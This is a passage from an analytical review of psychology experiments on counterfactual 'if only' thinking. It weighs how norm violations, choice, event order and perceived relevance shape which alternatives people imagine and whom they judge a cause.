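Dixon and Byrne cite earlier studies in which people were less inclined to undo an unusual route home if the driver had taken it to fetch medicine for his sick wife. The route is equally unusual whatever the reason for taking it, which suggests that people respond partly to whether a departure from routine was justified. Justification has more to do with prescriptive norms than with habit.

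### Choices and misdeeds

People usually break rules by choice, so they might undo breaches in their imagination simply because they tend to undo choices. In 1991 Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo told participants about a Mr Bianchi, who is delayed by four events on his drive home. Three are outside his control, such as a flock of sheep crossing the road. The fourth is his decision to stop at a bar for a beer. He arrives too late to save his wife, who has had a heart attack. When participants completed his "if only" thought, they mentioned the beer first more often than any other event, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not he habitually stopped at bars. Psychologists call this the controllability effect.

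However, all three of their experiments involved the beer, and people may disapprove of drinking on the way home. A later experiment by Markman, Gavanski and colleagues removed that problem. Players in a computerised wheel-of-fortune game either chose which wheel would decide their prize or chose where the wheel started and how fast it spun. Everybody got the same outcome. Those who had picked the wheel mostly wished for a different wheel, and the others wished for a different spin. Nobody had broken a rule or done anything blameworthy, so choice by itself makes an event easy to imagine differently.

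In *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, McCloy and Byrne (2000) reported two experiments on whether people imagine undoing misdeeds more often than other choices. In the first, Mr Ryan comes home too late to save his wife after visiting his parents, buying a newspaper, sitting in a traffic jam and stopping at a drive-through for a burger. In a preliminary test, people had judged the visit appropriate, the burger inappropriate and the newspaper neither. Participants undid the burger significantly more often than the visit or the newspaper. They undid those two only about as often as the traffic jam, which Mr Ryan had not chosen.

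The second experiment is the better test. Alan is driving to a sale at a stereo shop where the good bargains go within half an hour. On the way he takes a shortcut, posts a letter, buys cigarettes and runs a red light, in an order that varied between participants. Beforehand, 28 students had ranked six excuses for being late and six ways of making up time, from 1 (most acceptable) to 6. Among the excuses, posting the letter had an average rank of 1.9 and buying cigarettes 4.1. Among the ways of making up time, the shortcut averaged 1.4 and running the red light 5.6. Alan arrives late in some versions and on time in others, and this is either normal for him or happening for the first time. The 149 participants completed his thought, "Things would have been different if...". The table gives the percentage of first answers that changed each act.

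| Act | Late, for once | Late, as always | On time, for once | On time, as always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying cigarettes | 38 | 43 | 14 | 6 |
| Posting a letter | 13 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Running a red light | 0 | 3 | 47 | 47 |
| Taking a shortcut | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Overall, 49% of first answers changed one of the two inappropriate acts, and 13% changed one of the two appropriate ones. It made little difference whether the result was normal for Alan.

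When Alan arrives on time, people who imagine him stopping at the red light are imagining him missing the sale, which nobody on his side would want. A search for improvements therefore can't explain their answers, though it could explain the results with Dixon and Byrne's gamblers. As with the doctor who breaks a policy and saves a patient, people notice the breach and imagine it gone, whether or not they would want it gone.

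When Alan is late, almost nobody mentions that he ran a red light, though the students had ranked this as the worse of his two lapses. Stopping would only have made him later. People seem to notice a breach only if undoing it would change the result, so they look for acts that made a difference and then favour the improper ones.

Running a red light and stopping for cigarettes both count as "inappropriate" in this experiment, but only the first is illegal. Stopping for cigarettes is merely a poor excuse for being late, and some participants may have been objecting to smoking. The red light is the clearer case of a broken rule, and it also produced the larger effect.

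An earlier version of the experiment did not find the expected preference for changing inappropriate acts. McCloy gave 199 students a story about Karen, who drinks a few glasses of wine the night before an exam, donates blood the next morning, looks up extra references, and glances at her notes during the exam to answer a question. The students changed the two inappropriate acts (drinking and cheating) in 36% of first answers and the two appropriate ones (donating blood and extra reading) in 40%. When Karen passed, they removed the cheating in 13% of answers in one version and 22% in the other, and the extra reading in 27% and 29%.

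McCloy suspected a problem with the materials. Some students evidently thought, perhaps from experience, that the extra reading had confused Karen, and the events always came in the same order. Those are fair reasons to write a better story, but cheating in an exam is a clearer breach of a norm than buying cigarettes, and in this story students undid it no more readily than a trip to the library.

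### Children and the missing pencil

In *The Effect of Moral and Statistical Norm Violations in Children's Counterfactual Reasoning*, Genç and Nyhout (2025) adapted the pen story for children. Their first study involved 96 children in Britain, aged four to nine. In the main story, pupils in the Cats class may take pencils from a desk, and pupils in the Penguins class may take notebooks. Oliver, a Cat, and Freddie, a Penguin, come to the desk together and each take a pencil. A teacher then needs a pencil, but none are left. A second story with the same structure takes place at a football match and leaves a referee without an apple.

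The experimenter asked each child, "What could have happened differently so the teacher could have had a pencil?" Genç and Nyhout analysed only first answers and dropped the three trials in which a child got the rule wrong afterwards, which left 189 answers.

The second study replaced the rule with a habit. Its 95 participants, aged six to eleven, learned that everyone could take whatever they liked. Oliver takes a pencil every time he passes the desk, and Freddie always takes a notebook, until one day Freddie takes a pencil too. Genç and Nyhout removed six trials for the same kind of mistake, which left 184 answers. Two coders classified the answers in both studies.

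| What the answer changed | Broken rule | Broken habit |
|---|---|---|
| The child who broke the rule or habit | 109 | 80 |
| Only the other child | 2 | 13 |
| Both children, or either | 11 | 33 |
| The teacher or referee | 8 | 12 |
| The situation, such as the number of pencils | 8 | 8 |
| Nothing that would have prevented the outcome | 51 | 38 |

(Two of the 109 had the teacher or referee step in to stop the rule-breaker.)

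Children repaired the broken rule in 58% of rule trials and the broken habit in 43% of habit trials. These figures include answers that would not have prevented the outcome, such as saying that the teacher could have had a notebook. Those answers should be excluded, because a child who gives one has not preferred another way of getting the teacher a pencil. Among the remaining answers, 109 of 138 (79%) repaired the broken rule and 80 of 146 (55%) repaired the broken habit.

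Only two answers changed just the rule-keeping child, Oliver, though that would have got the teacher her pencil just as surely. Eight gave the desk more supplies or something similar, the counterpart of the bigger box, and eight changed the teacher, for instance by having her get there first. No other free-response experiment compares the norm-restoring alternative with so many others at once in a story this close to the original. But the stories are mostly about the two children and hardly mention the supplies, and about 70% of Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo's participants kept to events that the story had explicitly mentioned. People may therefore overlook the bigger box as much out of that habit as out of respect for norms.

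Some children suggested changes that fixed one rule violation but introduced another. One suggestion was that both characters could have taken notebooks, but then Oliver would have broken the rule that only Penguins may take them.

Genç and Nyhout mainly wanted to know when the tendency develops. They estimated how the probability of repairing the breach rises with age and found the age at which it passes 50%, which they treated as chance level. For the broken rule, this was about six years and three months, and the pattern was consistent by the age of eight. For the broken habit, it was about nine years and eight months, and even the oldest children were not reliably above 50%. The order of the stories mattered only for habits. Children repaired the broken habit more often in the first story than in the second, perhaps because hearing about one character who broke a habit led them to expect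 another to do the same.

The children could give any answer, and the table lists five kinds that worked, so 50% is the wrong baseline. A child who picked among those five at random would repair the breach a fifth of the time. A 50% baseline does suit a comparison between the two characters. Among answers that changed the conduct of only one character, 107 changed the rule-breaker's and 2 the rule-keeper's. For habits, the figures were 80 and 13. If habits made no difference, those two figures should have been about equal, so the children in the second study were clearly sensitive to habits, even though Genç and Nyhout describe the oldest group as at chance.

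The ages mark when half of all answers repair the breach, but an answer can fail to do that either because the child prefers another remedy or because the child didn't manage to answer the question. If the youngest children gave most of the 51 answers that didn't address the question, part of the rise with age is just children getting better at imagining alternatives of any kind.

The difference between rules and habits holds up better. Older children repair breaches more often, yet the children in the second study, who were older on average, repaired fewer. They also gave 33 answers that changed both characters or either one, compared with 11 in the first study.

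The first study can't isolate the effect of the rule. Smith's act is forbidden but not unusual, whereas nothing in the children's version suggests that Penguins often take pencils, and a child could reasonably suppose that they don't. Freddie's act would then be both wrong and unusual, and the 79% may reflect both.

### Readers and people who were there

*Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues, 2007) compared readers with people who went through the same events themselves. In this line of research, someone chooses between two envelopes, one containing an easy multiplication problem and the other a hard one, and has 30 seconds to solve the problem inside. According to *“If Only” Counterfactual Thoughts* (2021), readers of a story about someone who fails typically think "if only she had chosen the other envelope", while people who have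 just failed the task themselves typically think something like "if only I had had more time".

Across eight studies, Girotto and colleagues found that readers undid the choice of problem rather than the failed attempt to solve it, while the people who had made that choice altered features of the problem. They report that the effect does not depend on motives, which counts against the explanation that people who have failed are protecting their pride.

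*Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events* (Girotto, 2011), a follow-up, supports the earlier findings with four studies in which some participants watched another person choose the harder task and fail. Although the observers had no pride to protect, they answered as the actors did and thought of other ways to solve the chosen task. The proposed explanation is that doing or watching something engages attention more than reading about it does.

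Choosing an envelope breaks no rule, so these studies don't directly test whether people restore norms, but they do cast doubt on how far the story experiments generalise. A short story consists mostly of what its characters decided to do, and a breach is one of those decisions. The breach that readers of Alan's story were so quick to undo may be less prominent to someone in the car, watching the clock and the traffic. A fair test would have people break a rule themselves, or watch someone break one, before saying how things could have gone differently.

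The closest thing to such evidence is a 1995 study by Davis, Lehman and colleagues, who interviewed people four to seven years after they had lost a child or a partner in a car crash. At some time, 56% had imagined the crash not happening, and 48% were still thinking "if only". Several of the crashes had involved a drunk driver. Many of those victims' relatives imagined having done something differently themselves, and none reported imagining events without the drunk driver.

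The people interviewed were in the same position as Mr Jones's family, but in real life, and the result is starker than in the experiment, where a quarter of the answers removed the driver. People may have taken the wish that the driver had been sober for granted and not mentioned it. The interviews also depended on memory. But people were reporting thoughts they had had on their own, about an outcome that mattered deeply to them, and none of those thoughts undid the drunk driving, the clearest breach in the story.

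The relatives also differ from Girotto's actors, who blamed the conditions and did not imagine choosing differently. Byrne reports another experiment with puzzles that may help explain why. People who had done badly said that things would have gone better with more time, but that their next attempt would go better if they concentrated more. They cited circumstances to excuse a poor result, but looked to their own conduct for a way to improve. Parents who search their own actions years after a crash may likewise be looking for the point at which they could have prevented it, since they could never have controlled the other driver. On that reading, people focus on the conduct they could have changed, and who was in the wrong matters only incidentally.

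### Changing the facts and leaving the act

So far, repairing a breach has meant changing what the wrongdoer did, but a breach can also be repaired by making the same act permissible. Suppose Professor Smith takes a pen as before, but the receptionist has told him that morning to help himself. He now has permission, so he breaks no rule even though he does exactly what he did before.

In experiments that Tepe and Byrne published in 2022, people read about immoral acts and imagined circumstances in which the acts would have been moral. Afterwards they judged the acts less unacceptable than they otherwise would have.

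Participants were explicitly told to find such circumstances, so the result doesn't show that people think of them unprompted. These circumstances also wouldn't help if the question were how to get the teacher a pencil. If the Penguins class had had permission, Freddie would have been blameless, but the desk would still have been empty. Likewise, if Smith had had permission in the pen story, he would not have broken a rule, but there would still have been a shortage of pens.

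Undoing the outcome and undoing the wrong can therefore require different changes, which is hard to see in most of the stories because one change does both. If people cared only about a world in which nobody broke a rule, imagining that Smith had permission to take the pen would be as good as imagining that Smith didn't take it. "If only" questions about outcomes already favour imagining that Smith didn't take it. A question about the act itself, such as how Smith could have taken a pen without doing wrong, makes permission an obvious answer.

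### Whose norm people restore

In the stories about pens and pencils, it is clear who broke the rule. Accounts of rape are a harder test of the idea that people imagine norm-restoring alternatives, because people often have firm views about how the victim should have behaved. Kahneman and Miller guessed that a report focused on the victim leads its audience to imagine the victim acting differently, and two later lines of research are relevant to that guess.

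Byrne summarises an experiment, published by Branscombe and colleagues in 1996, in which participants heard a lawyer argue about how an attack could have gone if the victim had behaved differently. Participants blamed the victim more and the attacker less when the lawyer suggested that different behaviour would have changed the outcome. They did the reverse when the lawyer suggested that the outcome would have been the same.

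The experiment shows the effect an alternative can have once somebody has supplied it. The lawyer chose the victim's conduct as the thing to change, so the results don't show whether the participants would have thought of that change themselves.

The second line of research looks at alternatives that people produce themselves. Catellani, Alberici and Milesi (2004) had people read about a rape and say how things could have gone differently. People tended to change the victim's actions that did not fit their stereotype of a rape victim, which the researchers called the nonconformity effect.

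Whether these answers strictly restore a norm depends on whether a stereotype of how a sensible woman behaves counts as one. Such a stereotype is partly a prediction about what women do and partly a demand on them. If it counts, the readers did restore what they thought should have happened, but their view reflects prejudice, not anything the victim owed anyone. If it doesn't count, only the attacker broke a norm, and answers that change the victim's behavior but not his are evidence against the claim that people restore what should have happened.

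Counting any standard as a norm would save the claim that people restore norms, but it would make the claim hard to test, because almost any change restores some standard that somebody holds. Even the students who had Mr Jones drive through the amber light could be said to be restoring the norm that drivers shouldn't brake hard without need. To test the claim, researchers have to find out which norms people hold before asking for alternatives, preferably by using a different group of people for each step. McCloy and Byrne did this when they had a separate group rank Alan's acts.

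Attention may also explain some of these results without reference to norms, as it seems to explain the answers students gave on behalf of Mr Jones's family.

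## Experiments on remote causes and later events

In the pen story, the department could have ordered a bigger box the month before, or the receptionist could have borrowed a pen afterwards. According to the claim, people ignore both alternatives because the first is remote and the second comes after the problem. Psychologists have studied for decades how an event's place in a story affects whether people imagine it differently, mostly with stories in which nobody breaks a rule. They have found that which event people change depends on how the events are connected, and that people have no general tendency to avoid changing early or late ones.

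### Chains and series

Byrne gives the example of a student called Paul. A staff shortage made the library close early, so Paul did not study and got poor marks. When people imagine a better ending to a story like this, they undo the staff shortage rather than the early closing. Wells, Taylor and Turtle (1987) and Segura, Fernandez-Berrocal and Byrne (2002) both reported this preference for changing the first event in a causal chain.

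This counts against a simple preference for causes close to the outcome, because the shortage is the most remote event in the story. People probably choose it because changing it also changes everything after it, whereas a library that stayed open without enough staff would need its own explanation.

When the events in a story do not cause one another, people tend instead to imagine changing the last one. In the standard example, which Miller and Gunasegaram published in 1990, Jones and Cooper each toss a coin and win £1,000 apiece if the coins match. Jones tosses a head, then Cooper tosses a tail, and they win nothing. A different toss by either player would have won them the money, but most people say that the result could more easily have been different if Cooper had tossed a head. They also expect Cooper to feel guiltier and to get more of the blame, though neither player can control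 how a coin lands.

In *The temporality effect in counterfactual thinking about what might have been*, Byrne, Segura and colleagues (2000) examined a version in which two contestants have to pick cards of the same colour. People again mentally undid the second player's pick. The effect depends on the order in which the players act, even if the story mentions the second player first. Killingberg (2023) found the effect in two preregistered replications, with 211 and 664 participants.

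The psychologist Barbara Spellman proposed in 1997 that people single out the event that most raised the probability of the outcome, which would explain both patterns. Jones and Cooper have an even chance of winning both before anybody tosses and after Jones tosses a head, but Cooper's tail makes losing certain. In a row of dominoes, by contrast, the first push makes the last fall almost certain, and the later dominoes add little. Killingberg's third experiment, with 327 people, fits the idea that chances matter. The players drew marbles from a sack of 30 red and 70 blue ones, and the odds of the winning outcomes affected people's tendency to change the last event.

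The last-event effect is weaker in stories about ordinary life. Segura and McCloy (2003), in *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*, told 132 students about Maria, who does several tasks at home, such as ironing and making a phone call, and then goes out and has a car accident. The students said which task she might have skipped to avoid the accident. When there were nine tasks, 26% chose the last one and at most 10% chose any other single task. When there were six, 18% chose the last and 17% the third. When there were three, the last led by 29% to 19%, which was not a significant difference.

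These findings offer a reason, unrelated to norms, why people neglect the possibility of a bigger box. The order for pens comes first in the story, but the size of the box didn't make Smith take a pen, so the order does not start a causal chain that runs through his act. It is more like the first event in a series, and people tend not to imagine such events differently, whether or not anybody later breaks a rule.

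Smith's motives, by contrast, did lead to his act. Byrne reports that when one event is the reason for another, people imagine the second not happening. If Paul went to a party because he wanted to meet some old friends, people wish that he hadn't gone, not that he hadn't wanted to see his friends. Likewise, if Smith took a pen because he had left his own at home, people would probably imagine him not taking it. That would restore the norm, but the norm need not be the reason, since people also imagine Paul not going to the party, which broke no rule.

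### A breach in competition with a later event

Segura and McCloy's second experiment comes closest to comparing how a norm breach and an event's position affect what people say they would change. Eight of Maria's nine tasks were now household chores, and the ninth was reading a magazine, which she did only for herself. Segura and McCloy regarded this as a mild departure from social norms. They put the magazine first, fifth or last in the sequence and gave the story to 117 students.

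When Maria read the magazine first, 11 of the 35 students (31%) removed the reading and only one (3%) removed the last chore. When she read it fifth, 19% removed the reading and 12% removed the last chore. When she read it last, 40% removed the reading. Skipping a later chore is a downstream alternative that should have worked just as well, but it would have left the selfish act of reading the magazine in place.

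That is a large difference, but the norm is doubtful. The story introduces Maria as a housewife, and Segura and McCloy suggest that unspoken rules require her to finish the chores before sitting down. Not everybody accepts such a rule. Reading the magazine was also the only thing she could have skipped without leaving work undone. A student looking for something Maria could easily have skipped would pick it without thinking that Maria had done anything wrong.

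The experiment in *The good, the bad, and the timely* used an explicit rule. Alice and Zoe work in different rooms of the same company. Unknown to everybody, if both of them log in to the central computer at the same time, it sends an empty e-mail to an address that doesn't exist. The researchers wrote 18 versions of this story by varying three things:

- Alice and Zoe log in together at 9 a.m., or one of them logs in half an hour after the other.
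- The computer sends the empty e-mail, deletes spam that contains viruses, or deletes important customer e-mails.
- There is no rule about logging in, or Zoe breaks one. The company wants somebody free to answer the phone, so it allows only Alice to log in in the mornings.

Of the 2,022 participants, 1,283 read one version and said who had caused the result. They could answer Alice, Zoe, both, neither or not sure. The other 739 rated how much blame or praise each woman deserved for logging in.

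The effects of login order and rule-breaking were clearest for the empty e-mail. When nobody broke a rule and the two people logged in together, 81.5% of participants answered "both". When one logged in later, 43.9% named only that person and 39.5% answered "both". When the two logged in together but Zoe broke the rule, 80.4% named only Zoe.

In the critical version, Zoe breaks the rule at 9 and Alice logs in at 9.30, as she is allowed to. People who choose the later event should now name Alice, while people who choose the broken rule should name Zoe. The broken rule clearly counted for more, as 62.7% of answers named only Zoe, 14.7% named only Alice, and 20.6% said "both". The order may still have had some effect, because fewer people named Zoe than when the two logged in together, but the evidence for that drop (p = 0.007) did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set to allow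 for many comparisons.

If Alice had stayed off the computer at 9.30, no e-mail would have gone out, even though Zoe would still have broken the rule. Alice's staying off is therefore a downstream alternative that would have prevented the e-mail, just as Zoe's obedience would have. The experiment is still an indirect test, because participants named a person but did not say what they imagined that person doing instead. It was also biased against changing Alice's conduct. On a scale from −3 (very blameworthy) to 3 (very praiseworthy), people gave her 1.43 for logging in when the rule allowed it, and gave Zoe −2.00. Alice got credit for doing as the company wished, whereas the assistant in the pen story merely does something permitted.

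When nobody broke a rule and the two logged in together, a bad outcome made people less willing to name either woman as the cause. If the computer deleted customer e-mails, 43.2% said that neither had caused it, compared with 11.1% when the outcome was an empty e-mail. Many people seem to look for a culprit, and if they don't find one, they treat the loss as an accident rather than search further along the causal sequence. But none of the five answers let them name a remote cause, such as whoever set up the computer.

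### Carter v. Towne

When people must choose between Alice and Zoe, their answers can't show whether the breach makes Zoe seem more of a cause or Alice less of one. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) point this out in *Causal superseding* and ask people to rate each person separately. They begin with the 1870 court case *Carter v. Towne*, in which the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get at it, and the child found it and was hurt. The court decided that the defendant had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

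The mother and aunt's later carelessness thus changed the court's view of the earlier sale. Kominsky and colleagues explain this by sufficiency, an idea that later became half of the sampling model. Because the women hid the gunpowder carelessly, people readily imagine them hiding it well, in which case the sale leads to no injury. If the women had done nothing wrong, people would have less reason to imagine them acting differently, and the sale would seem enough to cause the injury.

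*Causal Supersession*, by Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, first reported the effect in 2014. In one story, Bill's wife finds the left half of a pair of bookends in an antique shop, and Bill then either buys the right half from a friend or steals it. The 2015 article added a new version of the bookends story and a version of the log-in story, in which Billy either breaks a rule or follows it and his colleague Suzy does nothing wrong. Both articles include the stories about the motion detector and the board game. The table gives average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much a person or event that stayed the same throughout caused the outcome.

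| Story and what was rated | Other cause normal | Other cause abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Bookends, 2014 (Bill's wife) | 4.78 | 3.02 |
| Bookends, 2015 (Sue) | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Log-ins (Suzy) | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Motion detector, both needed (Suzy) | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Board game, both needed (coin) | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Motion detector, either enough (Suzy) | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Board game, either enough (coin) | 4.27 | 4.46 |

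The effect disappears in the last two rows, where either cause alone is enough. The gunpowder case should work the same way. If the child had kept a second packet from the same sale in a coat pocket, hiding the first packet better would have prevented nothing, and on this account the women's negligence should no longer protect the seller.

Kominsky and colleagues considered two other explanations. One is that people divide a fixed amount of causation, but in the 2014 experiment the two ratings added up to 9.75 when Bill bought the bookend and 8.67 when he stole it. The other is that people want to clear the innocent person of blame. The 2015 bookends experiment couldn't settle this, because participants thought that owning the pair was a bad outcome if Bill had stolen his half. But in the version of the log-in story where the log-ins deleted viruses, there was nothing to blame Suzy for, and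 her rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 when Billy broke the rule.

These results support the idea that people imagine the breach undone, but they don't show that people neglect the alternative in which the seller refuses to sell or Suzy stays away. Suzy's rating falls because her act wouldn't be enough if Billy behaved, and people could take that into account while also imagining Suzy staying away.

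The experiments also don't show that a wrong has to come later to have this effect. In the log-in and motion-detector stories, the two people act at the same moment. Bill acts after his wife, but no version of that story puts the theft first. Kominsky and colleagues list temporal order among the questions for future research.

The court case is awkward for the claim that people restore what should have happened, because selling gunpowder to a child also looks like a breach. If it was, people could undo either the sale or the mother and aunt's failure to hide the powder better. The court in effect chose the later breach, but the claim doesn't predict which of two breaches people will undo.

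### Voluntary acts in a chain

A later act that breaks no rule can still take causal credit from an earlier one. Kominsky and colleagues describe studies of chains in which several people contribute to some harm, including Lagnado and Channon's *Judgments of cause and blame* (2008). One pattern in these studies is that people call the first person less of a cause if the second acted voluntarily. The usual explanation is that a free choice breaks the chain between the first person and the outcome. In the 2014 bookends experiment, people gave Bill's wife more causal credit if he had set out to get a matching bookend (4.26) than if any right-hand bookend would have done (3.52). This result points the other way, but it doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, because Bill acted voluntarily in both versions.

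Human acts also seem to attract attention wherever they come in the sequence. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains with bad outcomes, such as a forest fire. In some chains, an earlier event creates the opportunity for a later one, as when a man lights a fire and wind then spreads the smoke. People called the later event the cause when both events were physical, but called both events causes when both were human acts. The same group also asked, in work including *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010), whether statistical principles such as Spellman's could account for a preference for voluntary causes. In earlier studies, Hilton and others had found that people favour human acts over physical events regardless of their position or how far they change the probability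 of the outcome.

The preference for changing people's actions makes the claim about norms harder to test, because the breach is somebody's act and the neglected alternatives often concern things, such as a box of pens. An experiment that compares Smith's theft with the size of the box can't separate respect for rules from interest in people. It would help if the remote alternative were also somebody's choice, such as a clerk's decision to order the small box to save money.

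### Missed rescues

The order experiments provide little evidence about rescues that never happen, such as the receptionist borrowing a pen. Cooper's toss and Maria's chores did happen, and people change or remove them. To imagine the receptionist borrowing a pen, people have to add an event. Segura and McCloy note that people are more likely to delete events than to add them, which is another reason, unrelated to norms, to expect people to overlook the borrowed pen.

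The closest thing to a study of missed rescues uses stories of double prevention, in which someone disables something that would have stopped the outcome. In a story from Thanawala and Erb (2024), Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, and a scanner further along would block it because it lacks the required label. Brad turns the scanner on, Clara unplugs it, and the package gets through. When Thanawala and Erb varied the order of these acts, people were more inclined to call Clara a cause if she acted last.

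Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, argue that people more readily imagine recent events going differently. They fitted Quillien's correlation model to the ratings, letting the probability of keeping an event as it was depend on its position. The estimated probability was 0.92 for the first event, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. With these values, the model correctly predicted whether people would favour Anna or Clara as the cause in all four orders. On this account, when Clara acts last, people easily imagine the scanner doing its job, although that means changing a late event and leaving Anna's act alone.

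The evidence is indirect because participants weren't asked what they imagined. The correlation of 0.88 between the model and the data is also based on only eight average ratings. A simpler model, in which people give later events a higher causal rating, reached 0.81, and its predictive accuracy was worse by only about 1.5 standard errors. Anna arguably broke a rule by sending a package without its label, but the experiments didn't compare her with somebody who sent a labelled one.

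Nobody seems to have tested this part of the claim directly. A direct test would ask people whether they would change a norm violation, a remote cause or a later event, when any one of these changes would certainly have prevented the outcome. The story would have to give all three equal attention. The pen story could mention the clerk who chose the small box and the visitor with a pen in her pocket whom the receptionist didn't think to ask. The children who were asked how the teacher could have got a pencil seldom changed the teacher's behaviour, but their story had no such visitor for her to ask.

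## Experiments on which alternatives people find relevant

When someone finishes an "If only..." sentence, the answer shows which alternative they thought of, but not what they think of the others. A student who wished Mr Jones had taken his usual route home may have forgotten about the drugged driver, or may have thought of him and seen no point in mentioning him. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe tried to test for the second possibility by naming an alternative and asking participants whether it was relevant.

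The experiments were meant to explain more than causal judgement. Earlier experiments had found that when an act is wrong, people are more likely to say that the person caused the outcome, acted freely, did something instead of merely allowing it, and did it intentionally. Philosophers have argued that each of these judgements depends on what could have happened instead. If a wrong act makes its alternative seem more relevant, all four effects might have the same source.

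### Sam and Alex

People are not used to rating the relevance of possibilities, so Phillips and colleagues put the question inside a conversation. After reading a story, participants imagined two people, Sam and Alex, discussing it. Alex wonders how things could have gone differently, and Sam suggests an alternative, for instance that Professor Smith could have decided not to take a pen. Alex objects that, with so many other possibilities, this doesn't seem like "the one that's relevant to consider". Participants rated their agreement with Alex from 1 to 7. The researchers then reversed the scale, so higher numbers mean the participant found Sam's alternative more relevant.

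In the pen study, 399 people each read one of two versions. In one, only the assistants may take pens, while in the other, professors may take them too, and the receptionist's e-mails remind everybody of this. People rated the relevance of the alternative in which Professor Smith takes no pen at 5.08 when he broke the rule and 3.42 when he was allowed to take one. They rated him as the cause of the problem at 4.82 and 2.39, respectively. Professors typically take pens in both versions, so the difference in relevance can't come from how often they do it.

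Three other stories, all from earlier experiments, received the same treatment:

- A captain in a storm can keep his ship from capsizing only by throwing his wife overboard or, in the other version, her expensive cargo.
- A doctor disconnects a dying, unconscious homeless man from a respirator, either to let him die with dignity or because the man is wasting the doctor's time.
- A company chairman approves a profitable programme that will also harm the environment or, in the other version, help it. He says that he doesn't care about the environment either way.

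About 400 people took part in each study. The table gives their average ratings, with the morally worse version of each story first.

| Story and alternative | Relevance: worse | Relevance: other | Judgement | Worse | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain throws nothing overboard | 5.72 | 3.43 | He was forced to | 2.54 | 5.56 |
| Professor takes no pen | 5.08 | 3.42 | He caused the problem | 4.82 | 2.39 |
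| Doctor leaves the respirator on | 5.30 | 4.58 | He ended the man's life | 4.54 | 3.01 |
| Chairman wants to avoid the side effect | 5.54 | 3.41 | He acted intentionally | 6.00 | 1.87 |

If the captain had spared his wife, the ship would have capsized, presumably with both of them on it. People still found it relevant that he could have spared her, much as McCloy and Byrne's participants imagined Alan stopping at the red light even though he would then have missed the sale. An alternative can seem relevant because it removes a wrong, whether or not it improves the outcome.

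The doctor's story is a partial exception. Even when he acted out of compassion, people rated the relevance of leaving the respirator on above the middle of the scale. A breach raises the relevance of an alternative, but switching off a respirator is a serious decision, and people evidently think it worth asking what else a doctor could have done even when they find no fault with him.

These comparisons all concern the same act with and without a breach, whereas the pen experiments usually compare Smith with the assistant. Phillips and colleagues also compared the two characters, in a version of the study reported only in a footnote. About 400 people read the original story, with the rule, and rated both characters. They rated the relevance of Smith's taking no pen at 4.86 and of the assistant's taking none at 2.91. This is good evidence for the strict claim that people favour an alternative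 that repairs the breach over one that breaks no rule but repairs nothing. However, because everyone rated both characters, the contrast was hard to miss and may have widened the gap.

The measure has two weaknesses. Alex says that Sam's idea is not *the* relevant one, so someone who thinks it is one of several relevant ideas could reasonably agree with Alex. The ratings therefore mix relevance with uniqueness. Alex's remark also sounds rather callous when the captain has just drowned his wife, so someone who rejects it may be expressing disapproval of the captain more than a view about which possibilities deserve thought.

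### Which rating drives the other

A wrong act raised ratings of both relevance and cause. This could happen because relevance affects causal judgement, or because wrongness affects each separately. Phillips and colleagues looked for a link with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that here estimates how much of the effect of wrongness on causal judgement passes through relevance, the mediator.

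The analysis estimates the indirect effect, the part of the breach's effect on causal ratings that supposedly passes through relevance. It multiplies how much the breach raises relevance (1.66 points in the pen study) by how much higher causal ratings tend to be for each extra point of relevance, among people who read the same version of the story. To see how much the estimate might vary by chance, the researchers recalculated it on 5,000 random resamples of their participants. The resulting interval was 0.44 to 0.88 points, which excludes zero.

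The breach raised causal ratings by 2.43 points in total, so relevance accounted for between 18% and 36% of the effect. The share was smaller in the other stories, at most about 12% in the one about the chairman. Phillips and colleagues call the mediation partial and suggest that relevance may explain only a small part of the effect, or that their new measure may capture relevance poorly. They accept that a desire to blame the wrongdoer may explain some of the rest.

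The analysis assumes that relevance influences causal judgement and not the other way round. Phillips and colleagues tested the reverse model, in which the breach makes Smith seem more of a cause and this makes his alternative seem relevant. That model also fitted. Its indirect effect was between 0.95 and 1.61 points out of the 1.66-point difference in relevance, a larger share than in the original direction. The same was true of the other three judgements.

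The sizes of the indirect effects can't show whether the swapped model is the better one. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, demonstrate this with a made-up example in which the true model has an indirect effect of only 0.04. Reversing the arrow between the mediator and the outcome gives an indirect effect of 0.65, but the two models fit the data equally well because they reproduce the same correlations. Someone who chose the model with the larger indirect effect would therefore be wrong.

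The pen study randomly assigned participants to versions of the story, so their ratings can't have influenced which version they read. But the researchers did not control the ratings, so relevance may influence causal judgement, causal judgement may influence relevance, or something unmeasured may influence both. Disapproval is an obvious candidate for the unmeasured factor. Participants who were especially annoyed with Smith might call him the cause and also insist, against Alex, that Smith could have left the pens alone.

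Asking about relevance first, as Phillips and colleagues did with the captain who throws his wife into the sea, also doesn't settle whether people judge relevance before they judge him. They have probably judged him by the time they finish the story.

### Raising relevance without a breach

To test whether relevance affects causal judgement, Phillips and colleagues used a writing task meant to change relevance and nothing else. All 234 participants read the version of the pen story in which professors may take pens. Some then summarised the story, while others wrote about what other decisions the professor could have made. Everyone then rated whether he had caused the problem. The average rating was 3.04 for those who wrote about his other options and 2.34 for those who summarised.

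The other judgements moved in the same direction as when the act was wrong. People who wrote about the captain's other options were less inclined to say he had been forced to throw the cargo overboard (5.46 against 6.17). People who wrote about the doctor's options were more inclined to say he had ended the patient's life rather than allowed it to end (3.46 against 2.90). For the chairman, the researchers replaced the effect on the environment with a neutral side effect, a slightly older set of customers. People who imagined that he had wanted to avoid this side effect rated it as more intentional (3.47) than people who imagined that he had wanted it (2.83).

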